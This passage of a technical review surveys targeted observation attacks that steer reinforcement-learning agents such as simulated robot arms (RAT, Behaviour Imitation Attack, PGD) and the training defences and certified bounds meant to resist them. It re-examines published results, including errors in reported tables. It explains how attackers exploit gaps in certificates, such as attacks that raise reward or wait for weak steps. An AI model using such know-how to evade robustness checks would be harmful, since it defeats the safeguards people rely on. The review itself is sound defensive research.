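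### RAT, an attack that learns its goal from comparisons

Training an agent to resist steering requires an attacker that can steer it. Bai and colleagues developed one, RAT, for cases where the attacker has neither a ready-made target policy nor a reward function that describes the goal. RAT also does not need the victim's training reward. The attacker compares pairs of short behaviour sequences and labels the one closer to the desired behaviour. A reward model learns to predict these labels, and reinforcement learning on that reward produces an "intention policy" that carries out the behaviour. The attacker then learns to produce false observations that bring the victim's action distribution close to the intention policy's, as measured by KL divergence, with extra weight on the states that matter most for success.

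Bai and colleagues tested RAT on undefended agents in eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make each arm do the opposite of its task. In the other, the arm had to take an object to a place far from the intended one. For comparison, they adapted PA-AD and ATLA's attacker, known as SA-RL, by replacing the reward for harming the victim with a reward for the target behaviour. That reward was either learned from the same number of labels or the true reward for the target task. Averaged over the eight tasks, the success rates were:

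| Attack | Opposite task | Object taken elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| RAT | 91% | 85% |
| SA-RL, learned reward | 14% | 13% |
| SA-RL, true reward | 24% | 63% |
| PA-AD, learned reward | 26% | 1% |
| PA-AD, true reward | 23% | 1% |
| Random noise | 1% | 0% |

With the true reward, SA-RL did better than RAT on two of the eight tasks in the second set, including window closing, where it succeeded 99% of the time against RAT's 72.5%. The labels came from a program that used the true reward and made no mistakes, so human labels might give weaker results.

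Bai and colleagues attribute the adapted attackers' low success rates to a mismatch between the states these attackers encounter while attacking the victim and the states that belong to the desired behaviour. The intention policy helps RAT overcome this mismatch. Without it, RAT's success on the two opposite-faucet tasks fell from 84.4% to 0% and from 95.1% to 13.0%.

This supports the argument about what agents meet in training. If an attacker rewarded for a behaviour often fails to find the false observations that produce it, an attacker rewarded only for doing harm is unlikely to find them by accident. But how hard they are to find must depend on the set-up, because the learned attacker that Yamabe and colleagues used on the window-opening arm was also trained by reinforcement learning, and it nearly reached the highest possible score on the closing task.

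### Training against RAT

Bai and colleagues used the attack to build two defences. RAT-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training a RAT attacker. RAT-WocaR adapts WocaR's method of estimating worst-case value. It estimates the intention policy's reward and trains the agent to minimise that reward, without training an attacker. Bai and colleagues compared both defences with ATLA and PA-ATLA on four Meta-World tasks, over 100 episodes, under RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL. The table gives the average reward under the three attacks, with the reward under RAT alone in brackets.

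| Task | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR | PA-ATLA | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 668 (874) | 607 (774) | 497 (491) | 545 (469) |
| Door unlock | 615 (477) | 559 (525) | 389 (398) | 385 (393) |
| Faucet open | 465 (442) | 1,541 (1,223) | 466 (438) | 522 (610) |
| Faucet close | 947 (1,048) | 2,052 (1,369) | 538 (661) | 825 (1,362) |

A few published averages differ slightly from the averages of the individual results. For ATLA, the individual results average about 560 on door lock and 543 on faucet open, which does not change the order.

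On average, one of the two new methods came first on every task. The bracketed figures give less support to the idea that an agent resists the attack it trained against. Under RAT, RAT-ATLA did better than ATLA on the two door tasks but worse on both faucet tasks. On door unlock, RAT-ATLA earned less under RAT than under either attack it had not trained against. RAT-WocaR, which trains without an attacker, beat ATLA under RAT on all four tasks, although by only 7 points on faucet close. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. For example, RAT-ATLA's score of 874 on door lock has a standard deviation of 444.

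Bai and colleagues do not state whose reward these figures measure. Since they treat higher figures as a sign of robustness, the figures are almost certainly the agents' rewards on their own tasks (retained reward), not attack reward. An arm that scores 450 may have turned the faucet the wrong way or missed it altogether. Success rates would distinguish the two, but Bai and colleagues give them only for undefended agents.

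The comparison also leaves out the agents' rewards without an attack and includes no undefended agent, so an agent that earns 500 under attack might have lost most of its reward, or might never have learned the task well. As a rough guide, policies that Yamabe and colleagues trained for the two window tasks scored about 4,500. If rewards on the door and faucet tasks are on a similar scale, most of these agents did badly under attack, and even RAT-WocaR's best average was less than half of what a competent policy earns. The learning algorithm may matter too. Bai and colleagues say the comparison is for agents trained with the SAC algorithm, but they label one baseline ATLA-PPO, after a different algorithm.

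Training against a steering attacker may not be enough. If the agent in RAT-ATLA maximises only its own reward, as in ATLA, it has no reason to resist steering that doesn't reduce that reward, as with the delivery robot and its two corridors. To teach it to resist, the defender would have to penalise it for the attacker's gains. RAT-WocaR does something like this, which may be why it did better on the faucet tasks, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

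### When the defender does not know the target

The main difficulty for this view is that the attacker can choose a target after the defender has finished training. To use RAT-ATLA, the defender has to guess the attacker's goal and supply labels for it. The attacker may need relatively few labels for a new goal. With 1,000 labels, RAT made an arm trained to open a faucet close it in 69.7% of episodes, and with 5,000 labels it did so in 95.3%. Bai and colleagues do not report how their defended agents perform against attacks with a different target from the one used in training.

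Training against every target policy separately is impossible. A grid world with 25 squares and four moves has $4^{25}$ deterministic policies, about a million billion. But all of them are built from the same 100 combinations of a square and a move, so an agent that resists being pushed towards each move on each square also resists being pushed towards any target policy.

Training against many targets is connected to smoothness regularisation. The total variation distance between the agent's action distributions under the true and false observations limits how much an attacker can gain at a single step. An attacker reaches that limit if it values exactly the actions that the false observation makes more likely. A defender who prepares for the worst one-step target in every state is therefore minimising this distance, which smoothness regularisation also aims to limit. A defender who doesn't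 know the target thus ends up close to the view that steady actions are what matter. Training against particular targets makes more sense when the defender can name a few serious harms, such as a collision, and can tolerate an attacker having some influence over everything else.

A defender could train against targets drawn at random, rather than against one target or all of them. An early experiment with random targets involved attacks on actions, not observations. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) studied simulated robots that drive to a series of goals while an attacker alters their motor commands to bring them to other places. The robot's goal and the attacker's destination were both random each time, so the robot could not simply learn to avoid one spot.

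Of three ways of training the robot against this attacker, only fine-tuning an already competent robot under attack worked, and it worked for three of five robots. Training both from scratch together failed, as did training a new robot against an already trained attacker. Averaged over all five fine-tuned robots, the number of the attacker's destinations that the robot reached per episode fell from 10.82 to 6.04, while the number of its own goals that it reached under attack rose from 0.96 to 5.72. New attackers trained specifically against the three successful robots also struggled, which suggests that these robots had learned more than how to resist one particular attacker.

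This probably does not carry over to observation attacks. The successful robots had learned to use extreme motor commands more often, and Lee and colleagues found that such robots are harder to steer by altering their commands. An attacker who alters observations changes which command the robot chooses, so a tendency toward extreme commands may not help. Also, a robot whose commands alone are altered still sees where it really is and can correct its course at the next step.

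More recent work varies the attack's strength instead of its target. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned HalfCheetah agents against observation attacks. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength and poorly at much lower or higher ones. Training at random strengths gave broader protection. The best results came from adjusting the strength in each state so that the agent could still recover a set share of the reward the worst attack would take away. They reason that if an attack is too strong, for example when the agent has to cross a narrow bridge, the agent may never succeed and so has nothing to learn from. Lee and colleagues suspected the same cause when fine-tuning failed for two of their robots.

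Training against random targets might broaden protection in the same way as training at varied attack strengths, but the analogy is loose. An agent trained at strengths of 0.1 and 0.3 has some preparation for 0.2, but there may be no target halfway between closing a window and dropping a tool. The analogy is also loose because all the attackers in the 2026 experiments aimed to lower the agent's return.

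### Choosing among several policies during use

A defender could also adapt to the attacker it faces. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, train a small set of policies. They keep a policy only if no random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. In each episode, the agent picks a policy at random according to a set of weights, then adjusts the weights based on the reward it earned. Policies that do well against the current attacker gradually come up more often.

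The guarantee concerns a different kind of regret from the one Belaire and colleagues use. It is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best single policy in the set would have earned against the same attackers. For a set of $K$ policies, with $H$ steps per episode and a reward of at most 1 per step, the expected average regret after $T$ episodes is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}.$$

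With five policies, this falls to a tenth of the maximum possible return after about 3,200 episodes. Learning may be faster in practice, but the guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who strikes only once. The set must also contain a policy that performs well under the attack. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret compared with the best of all possible policies, even if the attacker can substitute only one false state for each true one.

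Adaptive selection removes the need to predict the attacker, but only for attacks that lower the agent's reward. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who tries to minimise that reward. Suppose one policy in the set is easy to steer into the right-hand corridor and another is not, but both earn the same reward. Adaptive selection then has no basis for favouring the second. If steering raises the reward, as it did in Space Invaders, the agent will learn to prefer the policy that is easier to steer.

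The update rule needs only a score for each episode, so a defender could replace reward with a score that also counts unwanted outcomes, such as visits to the wrong corridor. The defender would have to notice the attacker steering the agent as it happened, but would not have to foresee the attacker's target during training.

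## What certified bounds on actions and on return rule out

An experiment shows only how an agent fares against the attackers someone has tried. A certificate is a proof that covers every attacker within a stated budget, tried or not. An action certificate proves that no allowed false observation changes the agent's action at a given observation, so it blocks every attacker at that moment, whatever the attacker's goal. A return certificate proves only that the agent's total reward will stay above some floor.

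Return certificates guarantee only reward, so it is fair to expect them to do poorly against steering. Yamabe and colleagues expect this of all certified defences, but their reasoning does not apply to action certificates.

### Certifying an action from bounds on the network

To certify the action of a DQN agent, one has to show that its usual action $a^*$ keeps the highest Q-value at every false observation the attacker may use. For each alternative action $a$, Zhang and colleagues compute a number $u(a)$ such that

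$$Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\le u(a)\quad\text{for all }\hat s\in B(s).$$

If $u(a)$ is zero or less for every alternative, the action cannot change. Zhang and colleagues combine interval bound propagation with a convex relaxation, which bounds each nonlinear step of the network above and below by simpler functions. The combination gives much tighter bounds than interval propagation alone and takes a few times as long as running the network.

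Each alternative action has its own bound, so a partial result can still be useful. In the earlier example with Left, Right and Stop, the bounds ruled out a switch to Stop but not to Right. A defender who mainly fears one harmful action could check the bound for that action alone.

Zhang and colleagues report how often they could certify the actions of SA-DQN, whose training penalises other actions that come close to the usual one. They used a budget of 1/255 per pixel and an untargeted PGD attack with 50 steps.

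| Game | Certified actions | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

The certification rate was zero in all four games for an ordinary DQN. It was also zero for a version of SA-DQN trained on false observations found by PGD instead of on proven bounds, but that version still scored a perfect 21 in Pong under attack. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence that an attack exists, because the bounds may be too loose.

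### What an attacker can do at uncertified observations

In RoadRunner, more than half of the SA-DQN agent's actions had no certificate. PGD did not lower its score, but Oikarinen and colleagues calculated a Greedy Worst-Case Reward of zero for SA-DQN in the same game, assuming the attacker could induce any action the bounds left open. The true worst case could be anywhere between these two results, and neither measures whether an attacker could steer the agent toward a chosen behavior.

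At an uncertified observation, an attacker may be able to induce any action the bounds do not exclude. A single successful attack can put the agent on a different path, where certificates for the original episode may not apply. A guarantee for the whole episode therefore requires following every branch, which takes about $m^n$ runs with $n$ uncertified observations and $m$ possible actions at each.

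Even at BankHeist's certified rate of 98.4%, an episode of 1,000 steps would have 16 uncertified actions. With two possible actions at each of those steps, there are 65,536 sequences to check. At RoadRunner's rate, the number of sequences has 159 digits. These counts are too low if a changed action leads to further uncertified observations. An attacker who needs to change only one action, at a fork between two routes, would have 16 chances in the BankHeist case.

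A robot's actions are continuous, so almost any false observation changes them slightly, and a certificate can only limit the size of that change. Zhang and colleagues compute such limits for SA-DDPG, their method for agents that output one definite action. The limits were a few times smaller than those for the comparison agents in all five environments tested.

A limit on each action is hard to turn into a guarantee about a whole episode. Suppose a controller adds random noise to a single motor command, and a false observation can shift the average command by at most a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The two action distributions then differ by about 0.04 in total variation, so the attack has at most about a 4% chance of changing the action at each step. The chance that it changes any action is at most about a third over 10 steps. Over 100 steps, the limit is about 98%, which rules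 out almost nothing.

### Smoothing the Q-values

Randomised smoothing can certify actions without analysing the network's layers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) apply it to Q-values in *CROP*. They make many copies of the observation, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and average the network's Q-values over the noisy copies to get $\tilde Q$. The agent takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q$. This average changes slowly as the observation changes, because nearby observations produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies.

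If $a_1$ is the best action and $a_2$ the runner-up, the agent's action cannot change as long as the false observation lies within a distance

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

of the true one. Here $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values the network can output, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28.

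In the earlier example of Left, Right and Stop, let the averaged Q-values be 10, 9.9 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 20. If Stop were the only alternative to Left, the certified distance would be $0.64\sigma$. With Right available, it is only $0.006\sigma$. The certificate does not depend on the attacker's goal, but the certified distance is very small when the best two actions have nearly equal values, which is also when switching the agent from one to the other reduces its return least.

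The proof applies to the smoothed agent, not the original network. It also holds only with high probability, because Wu and colleagues estimate the averages from random samples and the range of Q-values from a finite set of states. Among the nine robustly trained agents they compared using this method, RADIAL had the highest certified robustness in Freeway. In Pong, the certified distance rose and fell periodically during play, so an attacker who can wait will regularly be able to attack when it is small.

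### Smoothing the whole policy

A reward guarantee that relies on action certificates becomes useless or impractical to compute if even one action lacks a certificate. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) avoids this by certifying the return directly. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before it acts. The attacker can concentrate its changes on the steps that matter most, but the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the episode cannot exceed a budget $B$.

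Suppose that without an attack some event has probability $p$. Under any attack within the budget, its probability is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. The difficulty in proving this is that an attacker can react to the noise in earlier steps, so the attacked observations no longer follow a simple shifted bell curve. Kumar and colleagues prove that reacting cannot push the probability below this bound. The bound is the one for an attacker who spends the entire budget on one component of the first observation.

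For example, suppose an agent's return is at least 4,000 in 95% of episodes, and $B=\sigma$. Under attack, its return is still at least 4,000 in at least 74% of episodes. If the return is never negative, its expected value under attack is then at least about 2,960, and repeating the calculation for other thresholds raises this bound. The attack may still change many individual actions. In Pong and a pole-balancing task, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee higher average scores against any attacker than undefended agents achieved under an actual attack.

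Later work tries to raise the guaranteed minimum return. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that earlier methods trained the agent on noisy observations without directly optimising the certificate. Their method, CAMP, rewards a larger certified distance at each step. The agent also imitates a second network that learns the task in the usual way, which stops the extra objective from distorting the agent's Q-values. CAMP's certified expected return was up to twice that of the methods they compared it with.

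Wang and colleagues' floor is also statistical. With 1,000 trial episodes, the estimated probability of reaching any given return has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, which they subtract before computing the floor. With 10,000 episodes, the margin is about 1.4 points.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a quantity that gives extra weight to bad episodes. For total reward $X$, it is

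$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big],\qquad \beta<0,$$

which for small $\beta$ is roughly the average return minus a penalty for its variance. They found that agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified floors than agents trained only for average reward, particularly at large attack budgets. Too much caution in training lowered the floors again.

Li and colleagues also describe CARRL, an earlier method that uses network bounds while the agent is running. The agent takes the action whose Q-value has the highest guaranteed minimum across observations close to the one it receives. This steers it away from potentially disastrous actions, but does not guarantee that its choice between two good ones will stay the same. If the guaranteed minimums for Left and Right are nearly equal, a small change to the observation can reverse their order. Kumar and colleagues add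 that the guarantee applies to the network's estimate of the reward, which may differ from the reward the agent earns.

### How much steering a floor on return allows

Suppose an agent earns 4,500 without an attack and has a certified floor of 3,000 on its expected return. An attacker wants a behaviour that is worth 500 to the agent. If steering succeeds in a fraction $f$ of episodes and the agent earns its clean return in the rest, the certificate requires

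$$500f+4{,}500(1-f)\ge 3{,}000,$$

so $f$ can be at most 37.5%. In general, with clean return $J$, floor $F$ and a target behaviour worth $v$ to the agent, the limit is

$$f\le\frac{J-F}{J-v}\qquad\text{when }v<F.$$

If the target is worth 3,000 or more, the certificate allows the attacker to succeed every time.

The 37.5% limit depends on what happens in the other episodes. If the attacker could raise the agent's return to 5,000 in those, the limit would rise to 44%. If failed steering attempts also reduced the agent's return, the limit would fall. An attacker may not be able to reach the limit, because the agent's true worst case may be well above the certified floor.

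Wu and colleagues derive a floor on the expected return and two stricter ones, a floor on a chosen percentile of the return and an absolute floor that holds in every episode. The table compares these floors with the risk-averse measure of Li and colleagues, using $\beta=-0.001$. In each case the floor is 3,000 and the agent earns 4,500 in the episodes where steering fails.

| What the floor of 3,000 applies to | Limit on steering, target worth 500 | Limit on steering, target worth 3,200 |
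|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 37.5% | 100% |
| Tenth percentile of return | 10% | 100% |
| Risk-averse measure | 6.5% | 100% |
| Return in every episode | 0% | 100% |

An agent with a floor of 3,000 on its expected return would usually have a lower floor on its worst episode, because stricter floors are harder to obtain. All of these floors help a good deal against targets that seriously damage the agent's performance, such as making the window arm do the opposite of its task, but none of them helps against a target that leaves the agent with a return of 3,200.

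### Attacks that raise the reward

The problem is clearest in the test where an attacker made walking robots exceed a speed limit and so earn more reward. Yamabe and colleagues also ran this test on robots trained with time-discounted robust training (TDRT), their own form of smoothness regularisation, which is strongest on the early steps of an attempt.

| Robot | Training | Reward without attack | Highest reward under attack |
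|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Undefended | 3,027 | 4,681 |
| Ant | TDRT | 2,944 | 3,425 |
| HalfCheetah | Undefended | 2,178 | 4,023 |
| HalfCheetah | TDRT | 1,970 | 2,606 |
| Hopper | Undefended | 1,405 | 3,198 |
| Hopper | TDRT | 1,310 | 2,190 |

Even a perfect return certificate, guaranteeing that the undefended Ant would never earn less than its usual 3,027, would permit this attack, because the attack raises the Ant's return. The attacked Ant and HalfCheetah both earned more than the fast policies the attacker used as targets, which earned 4,574 (Ant) and 3,688 (HalfCheetah).

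TDRT cut the attacker's gain by about 71% for Ant, 66% for HalfCheetah and 51% for Hopper. It has no certificate, as Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge, so a stronger attacker might do better. Still, it reduced a kind of steering that a lower bound on return does not address.

Wang and colleagues note that randomised smoothing can bound the expected return from above as well as from below. A defender worried about attacks that raise the return by making the agent speed could use the upper bound to certify that no attacker raises it past some level. With both bounds in place, an attacker could still steer the agent between two options that earn the same return.

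### Certifying against a named outcome

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues is more general than the use they make of it. It applies to any yes-or-no event in an episode, and a return above some threshold is only one example. The event could equally be that the arm closes the window or that the car turns into a particular street. If such an event has probability $q$ without an attack, applying the theorem to its opposite shows that an attacker can raise the probability to at most

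$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+B/\sigma\big).$$

Suppose the arm never closes the window in 10,000 trial episodes without an attack. Then $q$ is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Given that bound, no attacker could make the arm close the window in more than about 0.8% of episodes if $B=\sigma$, or about 33% if $B=3\sigma$.

This would be a certificate against steering, and it would not depend on the reward. The defender would need to be able to recognise the outcome in a recorded episode, but would not have to train against it or even think of it before training finished. The same noise also limits attackers with other goals, including goals the defender never checks. The weakness that Yamabe and colleagues identify therefore comes from certifying only reward, which smoothing the policy does not require.

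### Budgets, norms and unseen observations

Such a certificate may still be unattainable at the budgets used in steering experiments. Yamabe and colleagues let the attacker change every component of every observation by up to 0.3 times its normal spread. For an observation with 40 components and an attempt lasting 500 steps, the total change can reach $0.3\times\sqrt{40\times 500}\approx 42$ in the same units. With noise as large as the normal spread, $B/\sigma$ would be 42, and the limit on the attacker's success would be practically 100%. Much larger noise would restore the guarantee but hide almost everything the agent needs to see.

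The same conversion matters for images. A change of 1/255 to every pixel of an 84-by-84 image has a total size of about 0.33. Over 1,000 such images, the total is about 10.4. If the attacker can act at every step, a guarantee for an episode budget of 1 can therefore cover far smaller attacks than one for 1/255 per pixel, even though it may sound stronger. Li and colleagues' method allows several ways of measuring the total change, but not a separate limit on each component.

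Action certificates based on network bounds also hold only at the observations someone has checked. Zhang and colleagues certified every action in their Pong episodes, but a new episode can begin differently, and they consider it impractical to check every possible start. Oikarinen and colleagues decline to call RADIAL a "certified defense" because training with such bounds provides no certificate for data the agent has not yet seen. They also warn that the term may sound very convincing to non-experts.

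An agent can compute an action certificate for each observation as it arrives, but under attack it would compute the certificate around the false observation. If the true observation is within $\varepsilon$ of the false one, a certificate with budget $\varepsilon$ still proves that the agent would have taken the same action on the true observation. If the check fails, the current action might be the attacker's choice, so the agent could slow down or request help.

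## How robustly trained agents fared against targeted attacks

Yamabe and colleagues ran the main direct test of whether robust training protects against steering, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They trained simulated robot arms with six robust methods, and others without robust training, then tried to make each arm do the opposite of its task. A smoothness penalty protected the arms best. Arms trained against reward-lowering attackers, or trained to limit regret, were still easy to steer on many tasks. The published figures contain some errors, one of which may make their proposed method look better than it is.

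### Tasks and training methods

The tasks come from Meta-World, the benchmark that Bai and colleagues also used. Each robot arm receives 39 numbers as its observation and outputs 4 to control its movement. The ten tasks form five opposing pairs: closing and opening a window, closing and opening a drawer, closing and opening a faucet, pressing and pulling a handle, and locking and unlocking a door. The attacker always tries to make the arm perform the opposite of the task it learned. Task names below refer to the attacker's goal, so "window-close" means trying to make an arm that learned to open a window close it instead.

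The attack budget was $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on standardised observations, and each result is an average over 50 episodes.

All seven kinds of agent use PPO. One has no defence. ATLA and PA-ATLA train against learned attackers that lower reward, RAD limits regret, and WocaR combines worst-case value with partial smoothing. SA-PPO and TDRT rely on smoothness alone. TDRT's penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_t \gamma^t \max_{\hat s\in B(s_t)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

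where $\lambda$ sets its overall strength. SA-PPO uses the same penalty without the factor $\gamma^t$, so it treats every step alike. The factor comes from a bound that Yamabe and colleagues derive on how much any attacker can gain, whatever the target policy. Changes of action early in an attempt count for more in that bound, because they affect all the states that follow. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty at step 300 has only about 5% of its initial weight.

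### How strong the attacks were

Yamabe and colleagues used six attacks, which differ in what the attacker knows. Random noise requires no knowledge. Targeted PGD uses the arm's network to bring each action close to the target policy's, one step at a time. PA-AD and SA-RL, the learned attackers from PA-ATLA and ATLA, here maximise the reward for the attacker's task. Both need that task's reward function, and PA-AD also needs the arm's network.

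The other two are versions of Yamabe and colleagues' Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA), which needs only recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants. A separate network learns to distinguish these recordings from the attacked arm's behaviour, and the attacker earns reward when the network classifies the arm's behaviour as a recording. The black-box version compares both actions and states, while the no-box version compares only states. Four recorded episodes worked almost as well as the 20 used in the main tests.

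BIA is useful for testing defences because a tester can record almost any behaviour and check whether an agent can be steered into it, without writing a reward function.

The table shows the average attack reward over the ten tasks for undefended arms and for arms trained with SA-PPO. For comparison, policies trained directly on the attacker's tasks average 4,545. All averages across tasks in this section were calculated for this report from the published figures.

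| Attack | What the attacker has | Undefended | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | 972 | 575 |
| Targeted PGD | Network, target policy | 1,499 | 566 |
| PA-AD | Network, reward function | 2,363 | 602 |
| SA-RL | Inputs and outputs, reward function | 2,963 | 651 |
| BIA, black-box | Inputs and outputs, recordings | 3,147 | 416 |
| BIA, no-box | Inputs, recordings | 3,027 | 449 |

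Against undefended arms, both versions of BIA did better on average than the attacks that had the reward function. Against arms trained with SA-PPO, they did worse than random noise. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that when an arm's behavior is very hard to change, BIA may never make it behave much like the recordings, so the attacker's learning collapses. A reward function still gives useful feedback when the arm makes a little progress towards the attacker's goal.

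A test that used only BIA would therefore make smoothing look better than it is. On faucet-open, for example, black-box BIA brought the SA-PPO arm to 258, while SA-RL brought it to 1,763. Taking the best of the six attacks for each arm reduces this problem, though a stronger attack could still exist.

### The best attack on each arm

Yamabe and colleagues therefore judge each defence by the highest attack reward that any of the six attacks achieved against it. The table gives their figures for five tasks and the average across all ten. Lower figures mean better resistance to steering.

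| Training | Window close | Faucet close | Faucet open | Handle pull | Door unlock | Ten-task mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 4,505 | 3,409 | 3,031 | 4,268 | 3,421 | 3,229 |
| ATLA | 4,270 | 4,108 | 4,383 | 532 | 3,277 | 2,849 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,041 | 4,012 | 2,358 | 512 | 2,806 | 2,453 |
| RAD | 4,261 | 2,235 | 4,254 | 1,086 | 2,743 | 2,349 |
| WocaR | 575 | 2,829 | 3,012 | 33 | 1,073 | 1,687 |
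| SA-PPO | 485 | 1,559 | 1,763 | 10 | 787 | 765 |
| TDRT | 482 | 1,789 | 1,942 | 7 | 691 | 1,282 |

On window-close, the SA-PPO arm reached only 485 under the best attack, compared with 478 under random noise. A trained attacker with access to the reward function therefore did almost no better than random noise.

Noise is a useful baseline on the other tasks too, because an arm can earn attack reward without anyone steering it. On faucet-open, the SA-PPO arm earned an attack reward of 1,582 under noise alone and 1,763 under the best attack. Presumably the reward gives some credit for reaching towards the faucet, which the arm must do whether it is opening or closing the faucet. The score of an unattacked arm on the attacker's task would be an even better baseline, but the comparison of defences does not include it.

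Averaged over all ten tasks, the best attack scored about 190 points more than noise against SA-PPO and about 2,260 more against undefended arms. The clearest exception to SA-PPO's resistance was handle-press-side, where the best attack scored 1,888 and noise scored 817.

WocaR's results vary more from task to task. It did nearly as well as SA-PPO on window-close, but on faucet-open the attacker was as successful against the WocaR arm as against the undefended one. One would expect this variation from a penalty that protects some states much more than others, but nobody has checked whether the attacks on faucet-open took the arm through states where WocaR's penalty was weak.

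### Varying the strength of the penalty

The seven training methods differ in many ways, so we can't conclude from the ranking alone that smoothness protects the arms. Yamabe and colleagues provide better evidence by changing only $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty. These are the best attack rewards on two of the tasks.

| $\lambda$ | Window close, SA-PPO | Window close, TDRT | Drawer open, SA-PPO | Drawer open, TDRT |
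|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1,452 | 1,853 | 809 | 1,098 |
| 0.1 | 987 | 712 | 823 | 792 |
| 0.2 | 472 | 512 | 670 | 394 |
| 0.3 | 485 | 482 | 403 | 378 |
| 0.5 | 499 | 495 | 405 | 413 |

On window-close, even the weakest penalty cut the attack reward by more than half, from 4,505 with no defense. Stronger penalties reduced it further until it reached roughly the level that noise produces, after which there was little improvement. The main comparison used $\lambda = 0.3$, about where the improvement stops on both tasks.

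TDRT does not show this pattern on drawer-close, where the attack reward stayed above 4,500 at every strength tested. SA-PPO's attack reward there fell from 4,809 at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 5 at $\lambda = 0.2$, but the arm also became much worse at its own task.

### When adversarial training made steering easier

Adversarial training sometimes worked very well. On handle-pull-side, the best attack earned a reward of 4,268 against the undefended arm but only 532 and 512 against the arms trained with ATLA and PA-ATLA. On door-lock, both methods cut the attack reward roughly in half. These agents had trained only against attacks meant to lower their own reward, so some of their protection evidently carried over to attacks with a different goal.

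Handle-pull-side may be an unusually easy task to defend, since every robust method cut the attack reward by about three quarters or more. Pulling a handle may take a more exact sequence of movements than pressing one, in which case a little resistance would spoil the attack.

On the faucet tasks, adversarial training made agents more vulnerable to targeted attacks. The best attack on faucet-close scored 3,409 against agents with no defence, 4,108 against ATLA and 4,012 against PA-ATLA. On faucet-open, the best attack scored 3,031 against agents with no defence and 4,383 against ATLA. RAD, which does not use a learned attacker, also did worse than no defence on faucet-open, where the best attack against it scored 4,254.

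Some of the faucet-open result may be due to the attacks. SA-RL brought the ATLA arm to 3,952 but the undefended arm to only 1,448, hardly more than the 1,372 it reached under noise. SA-RL may have failed to find an effective attack on the undefended arm, because black-box BIA did find one. The difference under BIA was smaller, with the undefended arm reaching 3,031 and the ATLA arm 3,695.

The faucet-close results are harder to explain away, because all six attacks got further with the ATLA arm than with the undefended arm. PA-AD, for example, reached 3,907 with the ATLA arm and 1,241 with the undefended one. Even random noise reached 1,406, compared with 897 for the undefended arm, so the ATLA arm seems to have drifted towards the wrong behaviour more readily in general.

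Yamabe and colleagues say ATLA and PA-ATLA are weak because adversarial training protects only against the kind of reward-lowering attack used in training. That could explain why the training failed to protect against steering, but not why steering became easier, and it does not fit the handle-pull-side result. An arm trained under attack may learn to make large corrections when its observations suggest something has gone wrong, and a steering attacker could then provoke those corrections. Measuring how much each arm's actions change under false observations would help test this.

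### Errors in the published figures

The reported best attack reward for each arm should be the highest of its six results, but in eight of the 70 cases the full results include a higher figure. Six of these differences are about 100 points or less. For example, PA-AD reached 4,378 for the ATLA arm on window-close, but the reported best is 4,270.

The largest difference is for TDRT on handle-press-side, where the reported best attack reward is 1,928 but the full results list 4,067 for the SA-RL attack. If 4,067 is right, TDRT drops from second best on this task to third worst, ahead of only ATLA and no defence, and its ten-task mean rises from 1,282 to about 1,496, or to 1,500 after two small corrections on other tasks. But 4,067 may be a misprint, and the paper doesn't include enough information to tell which figure is right.

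The other sizeable difference is for PA-ATLA on faucet-open, where targeted PGD reached 2,832 but the reported best is 2,358. Using the higher figure raises PA-ATLA's ten-task mean to about 2,501. With all eight corrections, the seven training methods stay in the same order, but TDRT's lead over WocaR shrinks from about 405 points to 187.

Yamabe and colleagues conclude that SA-PPO and TDRT were the most robust on all ten tasks. This is wrong for TDRT on drawer-close even by the reported figures, since attackers brought TDRT to 4,860 and RAD to 4,588. With the correction, it is also wrong for TDRT on handle-press-side.

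These two tasks also account for nearly all of the gap between SA-PPO and TDRT. On the other eight, the corrected averages are 720 for SA-PPO and 759 for TDRT. TDRT's penalty fades as an attempt goes on, so an attacker who can wait until the later steps may face little resistance. This might have happened on drawer-close and handle-press-side, but the published results don't show when the attacks took effect.

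### How far to trust the ranking

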